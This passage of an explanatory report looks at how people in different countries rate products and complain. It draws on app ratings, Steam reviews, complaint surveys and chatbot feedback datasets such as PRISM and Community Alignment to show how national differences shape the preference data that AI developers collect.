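Apart from how people rate, countries differ in how strongly ratings affect what people buy. Kübler and colleagues mainly studied this effect, measuring how each app's sales rank responded to its ratings. Sales responded more strongly to the average rating in countries with higher individualism and uncertainty avoidance. They responded more strongly to the number of ratings in countries with higher power distance and uncertainty avoidance, and in richer and more equal countries.

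When some features of the game *Cut the Rope* stopped working, its ratings plummeted around the world within hours. Its popularity then dropped by 35% to 50% in countries such as China, Italy and Venezuela, but by less than 15% in Denmark, Brazil and Vietnam. The bad ratings seem to have deterred far more buyers in some countries than in others.

*Does national culture explain consumers' reliance on online reviews?* addresses the same question with more than ten million hotel bookings. Neither study can show whether people in a country rate strictly, since someone who relies heavily on ratings when buying may still give generous ones. Relying on ratings and giving them are still indirectly connected, because ratings influence who buys a product and only buyers can rate it.

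### Separate scores for each language on Steam

Steam, the largest online store for PC games, is a closer parallel to chatbot feedback because its reviewers give a positive or negative rating instead of stars. *Deciphering the Babel of Play* (2026) uses Steam reviews in 30 languages to compare opinions of the same games. The researchers included only reviews from August 2024 to August 2025, because updates can change a game and people's opinions of it. They treated a review's language as a sign of the reviewer's cultural community, which works better for Korean than for English because people in many countries write reviews in English.

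The sample contains 7.63 million reviews in English, 2.68 million in Simplified Chinese and 2.24 million in Russian, but only 350,000 in Polish and 288,000 in Korean. An overall score for a game can therefore hide what most Korean players think of it. Less popular games often have fewer than ten reviews in a language other than English, too few for a reliable comparison.

Steam's owner, Valve, stopped relying on a single pooled score in August 2025. Customers now see a score for their own language by default but can switch back to the overall one, according to GamingOnLinux's *Valve announce language-specific user review scores for Steam games* (2025). PC Gamer's *Steam launches language-specific review scores* quotes Valve as saying that separate scores would "better distill the sentiment of these different groups of customers".

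A game's low score among Korean-language reviewers is a useful warning to Korean buyers whether the cause is a poor translation, a slow server or a difference in taste, so Valve doesn't need to know which it is. A chatbot developer has to find the cause of a low rating before deciding what to change.

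## Complaining and staying silent

Reviews come only from customers who chose to write them. Researchers who study customer service also ask dissatisfied customers, including those who never contacted the company, what they did next.

### Five responses to a bad answer

Suppose a chatbot gives someone the wrong deadline for a tax return. The user could respond in at least five ways:

- Complain to the provider, by clicking thumbs-down or writing to customer support. Researchers call this voice.
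- Leave, by canceling a subscription or switching to another chatbot. This is exit.
- Tell friends, family or colleagues.
- Complain to a third party, such as a regulator or a consumer organization.
- Say nothing and keep using the chatbot.

The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished voice (complaining) and exit (leaving) from loyalty, which means staying with a provider despite being dissatisfied. The marketing researcher Singh later divided complaints by who receives them: the seller, friends and family, or a third party (Harris and Russell-Bennett, 2015, *All Anglos are alike?*). People often combine these responses, typically telling friends first, then the seller, and a third party only if that fails.

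Singh's three types don't fit every country. *Taxonomy of Consumer Complaint Behavior* used factor analysis, which finds behaviors that tend to go together. Data from individualist countries fit the three types, but in data from South Korea, complaints fell into just two groups, public and private. Koreans who would complain to a company also tended to be willing to go to a third party.

### Few complaints, many unhappy customers

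The number of complaints depends on how many people are dissatisfied and how many of them complain. If 10% of a company's customers in one country are dissatisfied and half of them complain, the company hears from 5% of its customers there. If 40% are dissatisfied in another country but only a tenth of them complain, it hears from 4%, even though dissatisfaction is four times as common.

The largest recent comparison is a 2023 survey of 28,400 people in 26 countries by the research institute of Qualtrics, a survey-software company. *Global Study* (Scutt and Quaadgras, 2024) reports whom people told after a very poor experience with a company. Respondents could give more than one answer. *What Happens After a Bad Experience, 2024* (Scutt, Temkin and Quaadgras, 2024) reports how often such experiences led people to spend less or stop spending.

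| Country | Told the company | Told friends or family | Told no one | Spent less or stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9% | 33% | 55% | 39% |
| France | 30% | 47% | 21% | 63% |
| South Korea | 30% | 48% | 22% | 50% |
| United States | 31% | 48% | 30% | 49% |
| China | 46% | 43% | 14% | 48% |
| India | 53% | 47% | 10% | 41% |

Indians were almost six times as likely as Japanese to complain to the company, but about equally likely to cut their spending. French and American customers complained to companies equally often, but the French switched to another company more often. The number of complaints is therefore a poor guide to how many customers a company is losing.

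Complaint counts are also a poor guide to how many bad experiences people have. People in Japan rated 6% of their experiences as very poor, and people in the United States rated 11% that way. Given the shares who told the company, this implies about 0.5 complaints per 100 experiences in Japan and 3.4 in the United States. The American complaint rate is more than six times as high, although very poor ratings were less than twice as common. The true difference in experiences may be even smaller, because "very poor" is an end point of the scale and Japanese respondents tend to avoid end points.

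How often people stay silent after good experiences also affects the feedback a company receives. In Brazil, 42% of people told the company about a very good experience and 33% about a very poor one. In Germany, the shares were 28% and 33%. If 70% of experiences were very good and 30% very poor in both countries, 75% of the feedback from Brazil would be positive, compared with 66% from Germany.

*Quantifying Service Impact in Multiple Countries* (Goodman and Hatanaka, 2017) reports surveys of more than 1,200 customers each at an American financial company, a Japanese utility and a Bolivian phone company. Only 22% to 41% had complained about their most serious problem. The others thought complaining would do no good or was too much trouble, or they feared conflict. They were significantly less loyal than customers who had had no problem. Goodman and Hatanaka, who are consultants, conclude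 that customers behave the same around the world. But each country was represented by a different industry, so the study can't separate national differences from differences between industries.

All of these figures are self-reported. *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* avoids this problem by using US law enforcement cases in which the victims were known. Areas with large minority populations produced far fewer complaints relative to their share of victims than other areas did. A regulator who counted complaints would have underestimated the harm in those areas.

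### Face, harmony and status

Researchers usually attribute national differences in complaining to culture. One explanation is saving face, which *Consumers' Attitude toward Complaining* describes as keeping one's social and professional position, reputation and self-image. A complaint can embarrass the employee who receives it and make the customer look petty. A second explanation is harmony, since a complaint turns a friendly relationship into a dispute. A third is deference to status, which could discourage people from challenging a doctor, an official or a large company.

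Liu and McClure's *Recognizing cross-cultural differences in consumer complaint behavior and intentions* (2001) found that customers in South Korea and the United States differed in both how they had complained and how they intended to. *Customer Complaint Behavior* (2015), by Blodgett, Bakir and colleagues, lists it among several studies in which dissatisfied customers in collectivist cultures rarely complained to the seller. They were more likely to leave quietly and warn other people.

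Studies of hotel guests suggest that concern for face may affect what people complain about. *Online Complaining Behavior in Mainland China Hotels* analyzed 822 complaints from Tripadvisor and the Chinese travel site Ctrip, and found they varied with the guest's age, the hotel's price and whom the guest was traveling with. Hotel Online, a trade news site, describes research in which price complaints were more common among non-Chinese guests (almost 30%) than Chinese guests (10%). The researchers suggest that complaining about the price would make a Chinese guest look ungenerous. However, posted complaints don't show how many guests stayed silent, and the two groups may have paid different prices.

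People in individualist countries can also be embarrassed to complain. Harris and Russell-Bennett cite a four-country study in which British tourists were the most embarrassed to complain. In their own 60 interviews, Britons and Australians differed in how they complained and in how their parents had influenced them, although researchers usually treat the two cultures as alike. But in the Qualtrics survey, 29% of Britons and 28% of Australians told the company about a very poor experience, so two countries can differ in how people complain without differing much in how many do.

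### The chance of a refund

Blodgett, Hill and Bakir (2006), in *Cross-Cultural Complaining Behavior?*, proposed return policies as a simpler explanation than culture for differences in complaining. Shops in the United States accept returns more readily than shops in most other countries, including rich ones such as France, Germany and Japan. Customers who expect a shop to refuse a return have little reason to complain, whatever their culture. Researchers who compare Asian countries with the United States can therefore mistake this difference in policy for a difference in culture.

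One way to separate the effect of culture from that of shopping rules is to compare people who grew up in the same culture but now shop under different rules. Blodgett, Bakir and colleagues asked 25 Indians living in the United States whether they would return an unsatisfactory product if they were in India. Of these, 56% said they would be less likely to try or wouldn't try at all, while 28% said they would behave the same way in both countries.

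The researchers then gave imaginary shopping problems to 68 Indians in the United States and 72 in India. Participants rated how likely a refund was if the seam of a new shirt came apart, and the average was 5.76 in the United States and 3.07 in India. For a jacket in the wrong size, the averages were 5.73 and 2.31. The groups differed much less on how likely they thought an exchange was (6.19 and 5.27 for the shirt). They did not differ significantly on any of five measures of cultural values.

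This experiment shows that the two groups expected different treatment, but it didn't measure whether they would complain. The evidence on complaining comes from the 25 written answers. People who emigrate may also be more assertive than those who stay. And because people judge their own values against those around them, people in the two countries could have similar scores but different values. *Cross-national differences in complaint behavior* (2018) later found the same pattern with people from China, India and Mexico. Refund and exchange policies had a large effect on whether people sought redress, told others or left, while culture had a minor effect.

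Neither explanation fits the Qualtrics survey well. People in China and India told companies about bad experiences more often than Americans did, the opposite of what most cultural explanations predict. Concern for face can't easily explain why 55% of Japanese told no one, compared with 22% of South Koreans. The refund explanation doesn't fit India well, because refunds were rare there but 53% of people told the company. Between 2021 and 2023, the share of people who told no one also rose by 15 percentage points in Japan and 9 in the United States, and neither values nor refund policies are likely to have changed that quickly.

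Indians reported using almost every feedback channel more often than Americans did, after both good and bad experiences, which could reflect acquiescence in how they answered the survey as well as their behavior. The refund explanation has better support than the cultural one when customers want their money back. It is less clear why people differ in giving feedback when they have nothing to gain from it.

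### Complaining to a chatbot

A thumbs-down button removes most of the awkwardness of complaining. Clicking it takes a second, no employee has to hear the complaint, and neither side loses face. If people stay silent to protect a relationship or out of respect for status, national differences in complaining should be much smaller for chatbots than for hotels. The refund explanation leads to the same prediction, because a thumbs-down doesn't earn a refund in any country.

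However, some reasons for silence still apply. People who think complaining will do no good have little reason to click a button that doesn't improve the answer in front of them. In two surveys of US adults reported in *Consumer Response to Negative Shopping Experiences*, only about a third agreed that they would express dissatisfaction by completing a customer survey, even though such a form is private. Users may also doubt that the click is private, especially on an employer's account.

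The Japanese results suggest a general habit of keeping experiences to oneself, which could also carry over to chatbots. After a very good experience, 57% of Japanese told no one and only 10% told the company. Fear of losing face or of being refused a refund can't easily explain this silence. If the habit does carry over, Japanese users will send few thumbs-up as well as few thumbs-down. The gap between countries is therefore likely to be smaller for chatbots than for shops, but it probably won't disappear.

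Unlike a shop customer, a chatbot user who dislikes an answer can type "shorter" and get a new one immediately. Users may therefore make many of their complaints in the conversation rather than through the feedback button.

### Finding dissatisfaction in users' messages

Developers already look for these complaints. Cursor, for example, counted dissatisfied follow-up messages when it tested its coding model. This method includes people who never click a button, but it is fair only if dissatisfaction is equally easy to detect in every language.

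Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, tested this with ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. They tried to identify the messages users sent right after those answers. One method converts each message into a list of numbers and flags messages unusually far from similar ones. They tried it on the user's message alone, then added either the user's previous message or the chatbot's answer.

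They measured how well each version ranked the dissatisfied messages above the others. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random one scores about the same as the share of dissatisfied messages.

| Language | Messages | Random ranking | Message alone | With user's previous message | With chatbot's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 824 | 17.8% | 20.0% | 32.8% | 27.5% |
| Polish | 152 | 13.2% | 15.9% | 16.7% | 37.5% |
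| Spanish | 29 | 20.7% | 25.6% | 30.6% | 41.0% |
| Japanese | 192 | 26.1% | 31.7% | 30.7% | 35.4% |

In English, adding the user's previous message raised the score by 12.8 points. "SHORTER" is hard to interpret alone, but after a request for an Instagram bio it looks like a complaint about the answer. The same addition barely changed the score in Polish and slightly lowered it in Japanese. It helped in Spanish, but that sample had only six dissatisfied messages, and the score fell by 15 points when the researchers used a different model to convert the text. In Polish, Japanese and Spanish, adding the chatbot's answer worked better than adding the user's previous message.

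Repeating a request wasn't a reliable sign of dissatisfaction either. An English speaker who asked for "10 more" ideas and then "5 more" was dissatisfied, as was a Polish speaker who repeated a question about parliamentary seats almost word for word. But a Japanese speaker who told the chatbot "no" and repeated which television program they meant had not marked the answer as dissatisfying. Saito and colleagues suggest that Japanese users may express dissatisfaction less openly, but this user openly corrected an answer without marking it as dissatisfying.

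The samples are too small to establish that these differences come from language or culture. Also, only the English detector had training examples, and even in English the gain from including the previous message nearly vanished with the other text-conversion model. Still, the results show that a developer can't assume a detector that works in English will work in other languages.

Suppose dissatisfied users write 20% of the messages in both English and Polish. A detector catches 60% of these messages in English but only 20% in Polish, and wrongly flags 5% of the other messages in both languages. It will flag 16% of English messages and 8% of Polish ones, so Polish speakers will appear to be dissatisfied half as often. If the developer trains on these flags, bad answers in Polish will receive fewer penalties than equally bad answers in English.

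The developer can correct the totals by asking some users in each language to mark the answers that dissatisfied them. These labels reveal the detector's hit rate $h$ and false-alarm rate $f$ in that language. If the detector flags a share $q$ of messages, the true share of dissatisfied messages is

$$d = \frac{q - f}{h - f}$$

For Polish, this gives (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.20 − 0.05), or 20%, the same as for English. But the formula can't identify which bad answers the detector missed. Training the chatbot to avoid them requires a detector that works in Polish.

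## Where chatbot users are and who sends feedback

The amount of feedback a developer gets from a country depends on how many people there use the chatbot, how many conversations they have, and how often they leave a rating. For any period, such as a month, the number of rated conversations is

$$V = N \times c \times f$$

Here $N$ is the number of users, $c$ is the average number of conversations per user, and $f$ is the feedback rate, the share of conversations that users rate. A developer can count single answers instead of conversations, as long as $c$ and $f$ use the same unit. The three invented countries below send the same amount of feedback for different reasons.

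| Country | Users | Conversations per user | Feedback rate | Rated conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 million | 10 | 1% | 10 million |
| B | 25 million | 40 | 1% | 10 million |
| C | 25 million | 10 | 4% | 10 million |

Feedback rates are usually low, so a difference that looks trivial, such as 2% instead of 1%, has the same effect as doubling the number of users. Companies publish a lot about where their users are, less about how active those users are, and almost nothing about how often they rate responses.

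### Users by country

More than 1 billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). OpenAI began publishing research on how people use ChatGPT with a 2025 study by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, and now regularly updates its figures in a series called Signals. Signals ranks countries by how much their people use ChatGPT, but its charts don't show how many users each country has.

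Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a newspaper column that India had 100 million weekly ChatGPT users, according to TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI’s Second-Largest Market*. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users worldwide at the time, so roughly one in eight was in India.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that since July 2023, the number of weekly users has grown fastest in Africa and Asia, and in countries with low incomes, education and life expectancy. This is relative growth, which reveals little about how many users a country has now. A country that goes from 10,000 users to 1 million has grown a hundredfold but added far fewer users than one that goes from 50 million to 60 million.

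Microsoft estimates the share of each country's working-age population that uses generative AI of any kind. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which adjusts anonymized data on the use of Microsoft's products for access to devices and use on phones. The worldwide share was 18.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to a Chinese summary of the latest figures, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The share was 28.8% in the Global North (broadly, the richer countries) and 16.2% in the Global South. It was 64.3% in Singapore, 40.6% in South Korea, 33.0% in the United States and 24.7% in Japan.

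Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that these estimates are less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China, where Microsoft's data are limited. The estimates also don't show which company's chatbot people use, and so which company receives their feedback.

Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found lower AI adoption in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak a language with little text available for training, even after adjusting for national income and internet access. Microsoft (2026) also attributes some of the recent growth in Asia to AI's improving abilities in Asian languages. If poor answers keep people from using a chatbot at all, the developer never receives their thumbs-down, and could receive few complaints in the languages with the worst answers.

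### Total use and use per person

A country can produce a large share of all conversations because its people use a chatbot heavily or just because there are so many of them. To separate the two, Anthropic calculates a usage index for its chatbot, Claude:

$$\text{usage index} = \frac{\text{country's share of Claude.ai use}}{\text{country's share of the world's working-age population}}$$

In November 2025, India accounted for 5.8% of all Claude use, second only to the United States, but Anthropic ranked it 101st of 116 countries in use per working-age person. Business Today's *India ranks low on Claude usage, but leads in coding* (2026) reports that India ranked 98th in the next edition, with an index of 0.28, where 1 means a country uses Claude as much as its population would predict. In Singapore, nearly two-thirds of working-age people use AI, but the country has only about six million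 inhabitants, far fewer than India's 100 million ChatGPT users.

The amount of feedback in a pool depends on total use, so figures adjusted for population can be misleading. Anthropic (2026) reports that the top 20 countries' share of population-adjusted use rose from 45% to 48% between November 2025 and February 2026. In these figures, a small country of heavy users can count for more than a huge country of light users, so the top 20 didn't necessarily produce 48% of conversations.

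OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) ranks countries by messages per person. In the first quarter of 2026, Japan was 35th, Brazil 42nd, Mexico 54th and Tanzania 96th. Multiplying messages per person by population would give a country's total messages, which covers the first two factors in the formula. But the map in OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, still shows only ranks, so readers can't tell from it whether people in Japan send twice as many messages as people in Mexico or only slightly more. The data also leave out company accounts and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex.

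Even the actual number of messages per person wouldn't show how many people sent them. A country averages 5 messages a week per person if half its people send 10 each, but also if a tenth of them send 50 each. In the second case, any feedback comes from a much smaller group.

People also use a chatbot more as they get used to it. OpenAI found that ChatGPT users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. Countries where most users are new may therefore produce fewer conversations per user for now and catch up later.

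The people who use a chatbot may also differ from the rest of their country. Four Indian states, Maharashtra, Tamil Nadu, Karnataka and Delhi, account for over half of India's Claude use. About 45% of Claude tasks in India are related to software, the highest share of any country. OpenAI infers gender from first names and finds that Pakistan and Bangladesh are among the countries where people with typically masculine names account for the largest share of ChatGPT use. A pool with many ratings from India or Pakistan may still contain few from most kinds of people who live there.

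### Country and language are different things

More than half of active ChatGPT users now write mainly in a language other than English. The most common of these languages are Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. India is ChatGPT's second-largest market, but none of these is a major language there. This suggests that many Indian users write in English, although they could also be split among so many languages that none ranks near the top.

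In its analysis of the fastest-growing languages, OpenAI assigns each user one language, the one used in the largest share of their messages. Someone who writes 60% of their messages in English and 40% in Hindi counts only as an English user. The figures also count users rather than messages, so English could still account for most messages if English users are more active.

To know whose feedback it has, a developer needs counts of ratings for each combination of country and language. Sorting ratings only by language groups Americans with Indians who write in English, and Mexicans with Spaniards. Sorting them only by country groups people who write in their first language with people who write in their second, and these groups may use the same rating scale differently. OpenAI's reports give figures by country and by language, but not for combinations of the two.

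### What public conversation data can show

Researchers outside chatbot companies often rely on public collections of conversations. One of the largest, WildChat, comes from people who agreed to let researchers collect their conversations in exchange for free access to a chatbot. The latest release covers conversations from April 2023 to July 2025 and records the country and detected language of each.

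In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026) found 65 languages in the 37,845 WildChat conversations from Australia. English accounted for 60.7%, Persian for 11.3%, and Chinese, Russian, French and Yoruba for between 3% and 6% each. The researchers take this as a sign that Australians use ChatGPT in many languages.

The way the data were collected could explain much of this variety. Persian speakers are a small part of Australia's population, so 11.3% is surprisingly high. The figures count conversations, not people, so a few very active users could have produced most of the roughly 4,300 Persian conversations. Free access also especially attracts people who can't easily get ChatGPT, which OpenAI doesn't offer in Iran, China or Russia. Some people in those countries may have connected through servers in Australia.

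Errors in language detection may also contribute, particularly for Yoruba. In *An bhfuil Gaeilge agat?*, Creo found that software often misidentified the language of short messages, for example labeling "Test" as Estonian, so he discarded conversations that opened with fewer than five words.

WildChat's users also talk about different things. Ma and colleagues classified 61.1% of the Australian conversations as related to work, compared with 37.3% in OpenAI's worldwide data. At least part of this gap probably comes from who uses WildChat rather than a national difference, because their samples from four other countries were also above OpenAI's figure, ranging from 40.9% in the United Kingdom to 83.8% in China.

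Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes the opposite problem, that public datasets lean toward casual use. About a third of Claude conversations are for coding, so WildChat could be more casual than Claude use and still more work-oriented than ChatGPT use. WildChat is therefore not a safe guide to the users of either chatbot.

Public data give a rough idea of how long conversations are in different languages. Creo combined an earlier release of WildChat with LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations. Among the 28 European languages he studied, conversations averaged 3.7 messages in English, 3.8 in Polish, 4.2 in French, 4.6 in Spanish and 4.8 in Portuguese. If users rated the same share of answers in every language, 100 Portuguese conversations would produce about 30% more ratings than 100 English ones. But people who volunteer for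 these collections may have longer or shorter conversations than ordinary users.

### compar:IA, a French collection of preferences

Developers and researchers have little public data for training AI on people's preferences in languages other than English. French makes up only 1.5% of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. In October 2024 the French government launched a website called compar:IA to help fill the gap.

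Visitors to the site type any question and receive answers from two unnamed chatbots. They can continue the conversation, react to individual messages and vote for the chatbot they prefer. The site then reveals the models' names and estimates how much energy they used. Visitors don't need an account, but they must agree to let others reuse their data.

*compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) reports that by February 7, 2026, the site had received more than 300,000 visitors and collected over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes. Of the roughly 401,000 prompts included in a language count, about 89% were in French and 9% in English. The government publishes the conversations, votes and reactions, except the roughly 5% of conversations that appear to contain personal information. Anyone can study the data, but the licenses of some models forbid using their answers for training.

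The site has greatly increased the amount of public data in French, but its users aren't a representative sample of French speakers. Schools and universities use it widely, and science, technology and education account for 32% of the topics. This imbalance may grow, because Pix, a national platform for digital skills, has added the site to its AI lessons, and the team expects more than 1.5 million students to use it through Pix in 2026. Because users don't have accounts, the team can't easily tell how many votes came from the same person. A prompt in French can also come from Belgium, Canada or Senegal as well as France.

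Since November 2025 the team has adapted the site to other languages, starting with plans for a Danish dataset. This approach could work well for languages with few users, because a government can recruit people through schools and public services instead of waiting for them to click a feedback button in a commercial chatbot. These recruits would still differ from the people who ordinarily use the chatbot in that language.

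### How often people rate

The most detailed published feedback rate comes from a coding assistant that Google built for its own programmers. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of use by 372 programmers, randomly sampled from those who had made more than ten requests. The programmers had about 6,300 conversations containing 36,000 turns, and clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 turns (0.6%) in about 120 conversations (2%).

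The formula works here in either unit. Each programmer had about 17 conversations, and 372 × 17 × 2% is about 126, close to the reported 120. The 120 rated conversations came from at most 120 programmers, so at least about two-thirds of the sample left no rating in nine weeks. The ratings represent a minority of users even within one company. The sample also excludes people who rarely used the assistant, whose feedback rate may differ.

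Nam and colleagues then used a language model to look for praise and frustration in the programmers' own messages. It found them in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times the share with a thumbs rating. Negative messages were about seven times as common as positive ones, perhaps because people must say what is wrong to get a better answer but don't need to reply to a good one. In a check of 150 messages, the model agreed with human readers on 75%. A developer who switches from buttons to this method gets far more feedback but in a different mix, mostly complaints.

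How much feedback a product gets depends heavily on the kind it asks for. The table compares Google's feedback rate with the rates for compar:IA and for the hearts that Han and colleagues studied at Meta.

| Product | Feedback | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | Heart on a message | 0.1% of messages |
| Google's coding assistant | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | 0.6% of turns |
| compar:IA | Vote for one of two chatbots | 42 votes per 100 prompts |

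People visit compar:IA to compare chatbots, and they learn which models they used only after giving feedback, so they have a reason to vote. Sending a heart requires a hidden gesture and gives the user nothing in return. These differences are far larger than the nearly sixfold gap between India and Japan in the share of people who told a company about a very poor experience. Comparing feedback rates between two countries would therefore be meaningless unless users in both had the same buttons in the same places.

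None of these three sources breaks down its rate by country or language. The usage reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft cover users, messages, topics and tasks, but not how often people rate answers. No large developer appears to have published feedback rates by country or language, although calculating them requires only the number of ratings and the number of answers for each group.

Without these rates, nobody outside the companies can tell whether the most vocal groups contribute more than their share of ratings. The United States, Claude's largest market, accounted for 21.6% of its use in Anthropic's 2025 figures, about 3.7 times the November 2025 share of India, the second largest. Indian users would therefore have to rate more than about 3.7 times as often as Americans to send more ratings. In the Qualtrics survey of customers, Indians were 1.7 times as likely as Americans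 to tell a company about a very poor experience. If the same ratio held for rating chatbot answers, Americans would still send about 2.2 times as many ratings as Indians.

Developers that publish feedback rates should also break them down by task, because people in different countries use chatbots for different things. Software makes up an unusually large share of Claude use in India. In Brazil and Colombia, more than 10% of ChatGPT messages involve images or other media, compared with 7.8% worldwide. If people everywhere rate pictures more often than code, a country where people make many pictures will have a higher feedback rate than one where they write a lot of code, even if people in both are equally willing to give feedback.

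## What people in different countries prefer in AI answers

The number of ratings from each country matters most if people in different countries prefer different answers. If everyone preferred the same answers, a chatbot would still learn those preferences from ratings that came mostly from one country. But groups with the same preferences can give different ratings, so researchers have to separate which answer people prefer from how high they score it. The table shows three invented groups that rate the same two answers from 1 to 100.

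| Group | Chatty answer | Formal answer | Average | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 75 | Chatty |
| B | 60 | 50 | 55 | Chatty |
| C | 70 | 80 | 75 | Formal |

Groups A and B prefer the same answer, although B's scores are 20 points lower. A and C have the same average score but opposite preferences. Someone who compared only the averages would notice that B gives lower scores than A but miss that A and C disagree about which answer is better.

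### PRISM

Much of the research on this question starts from PRISM, a dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). They recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. In late 2023, these people had 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. The researchers asked each person to have two conversations about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial in their community.

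Up to four models answered each participant's opening message. The participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100 that the participant couldn't see. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two answers per turn.

Kirk and colleagues ranked the models by which answers each person scored higher in the same conversation, so how generous or strict a person was overall did not affect the ranking. The ranking still changed with where people came from. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among US participants, a small Llama model from Meta was seven places lower in Asia, and a Mistral model was seven places higher in Africa. The ranking also changed with the topic. Zephyr, a small open model, did well in controversial conversations but not in unguided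 ones, while Anthropic's Claude 2 did the opposite.

Some of the regional differences in model rankings may be due to chance, because rankings from random samples of 100 people also varied from sample to sample. People also chose their own topics, so a model could rank lower in Asia because it had less information about the topics people there chose.

The researchers then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everyone, using representative samples from the United States and Britain. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that suited the population poorly. When only men, only white people or only older people chose, the model tended to suit everyone else less well. When 100 white Americans chose, the average result for the whole population was better than when a representative group of 100 Americans did, but non-white people were worse off. People in the US sample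 also disagreed about the best model. Even the most popular one was their top choice only 45% of the time when it was among the answers they saw, compared with about 25% by chance.

Scores in PRISM cluster at 1, 50 and 100. A 50 can mean that the person never moved the slider, which is easy to mistake for a deliberate middle rating. Scores also rose after the opening turn, because people then rated only the model they had liked best. A group that has longer conversations could therefore have a higher average without rating more generously.

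PRISM's sample is less global than "75 countries" suggests. More than 40% of participants came from the United States and Britain, and over 65% were white (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, *PLURAL*, 2026).

### Community Alignment

Raters can only show a preference among the answers they are given. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the models write only secular answers, religious raters have to choose among those, and their choices make them appear to agree with everyone else.

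To find out how much people disagree when they have a real choice, the researchers commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey nationally representative samples of 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 in total. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel tips, and chose among four answers to each. One was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3, two reflected opposite values, and one was balanced.

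Most of the requests tested two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, which stress religion, family and authority, to secular-rational values, which stress reason and individual autonomy. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which stress tolerance and a say in decisions.

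People's preferences varied widely within each country, but the five countries looked similar overall, with scores centered near the balanced position. The two dimensions explain much of the difference between countries in the World Values Survey, but they didn't distinguish these five countries when people chose answers to everyday requests.

However, this analysis leaves out every choice of the default answer, which could have hidden differences in values because the default usually leaned toward secular-rational or self-expression values. Preference for the default also differed greatly between countries. Americans picked it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. Careless answering might explain the low Indian figure, since someone clicking at random would choose the default only 25% of the time. Poor Hindi from Llama can't explain it, because professional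 translators worked from the same English answers for every country.

Leaving out the default may also exaggerate the disagreement within countries. The average American chose an answer other than the default only about eight times, and five or six of those choices concerned the two dimensions. Each person's score is based on so few choices that chance alone would make people look different from one another.

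The researchers also had 21 models answer the same requests. In English, almost all of the models leaned toward secular-rational and self-expression values, and their answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. Developers usually create the answers that raters choose from by sampling several independently. A set of four such answers included a traditional one only 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. Drawing on many models, as PRISM did, didn't help much, because the models leaned the same way. When the researchers instead asked one model to write four answers together that represented diverse values, the set included a traditional answer 60% of the time and a survival-oriented one 53% of the time.

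Community Alignment, a dataset built with this approach, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of answers, so researchers can see directly where people disagree. With PRISM, researchers can only compare people who happened to ask similar questions.

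### Factual quality and values

People seem to agree more about how much factuality matters in a language model than about how much it matters that the model reflects their values. Before their conversations, PRISM's participants rated how important various qualities were in a language model, from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. Alignment with their values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26. The scale explains part of the difference in spread, because scores close to 100 have little room to vary.

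Native speakers of the same language also largely agree about answers that require local knowledge. In *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025), native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese used a scale from 1 to 10 to rate 31,700 answers to 3,490 questions on topics such as social norms, proverbs and daily habits. When additional annotators rated some of the same answers, their scores correlated with the original ones at about 0.9 in each language.

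This agreement comes from only two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese annotators, who did the main rating. Nine models of very different sizes wrote most of the answers, so obvious differences in quality probably made it easier to agree. CARE also doesn't show whether Chinese and Japanese raters would choose differently between the same two answers, because each group rated answers to its own set of questions. Training on this small dataset improved models' cultural answers more than training on larger general datasets did.

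For *Beyond Cultural Knowledge*, Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues (2026) collected 1,623 prompts on which they expected Arab and Western views to differ, covering subjects such as religion, gender roles, family and politics. Six models answered each prompt. Three native Arabic speakers rated each answer's cultural appropriateness from 1 to 5 and explained their scores, producing 29,214 ratings in total. The raters came from Egypt, Sudan, Syria, Qatar and Algeria.

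Google's Gemini 3.1 averaged 3.84 and Fanar 2.0, a model built for Arabic speakers, averaged 3.83. OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 3.55. The table shows how often raters gave certain reasons for scoring an answer 1 or 2.

| Reason for a low score | Gemini 3.1 | GPT-5 | Fanar 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
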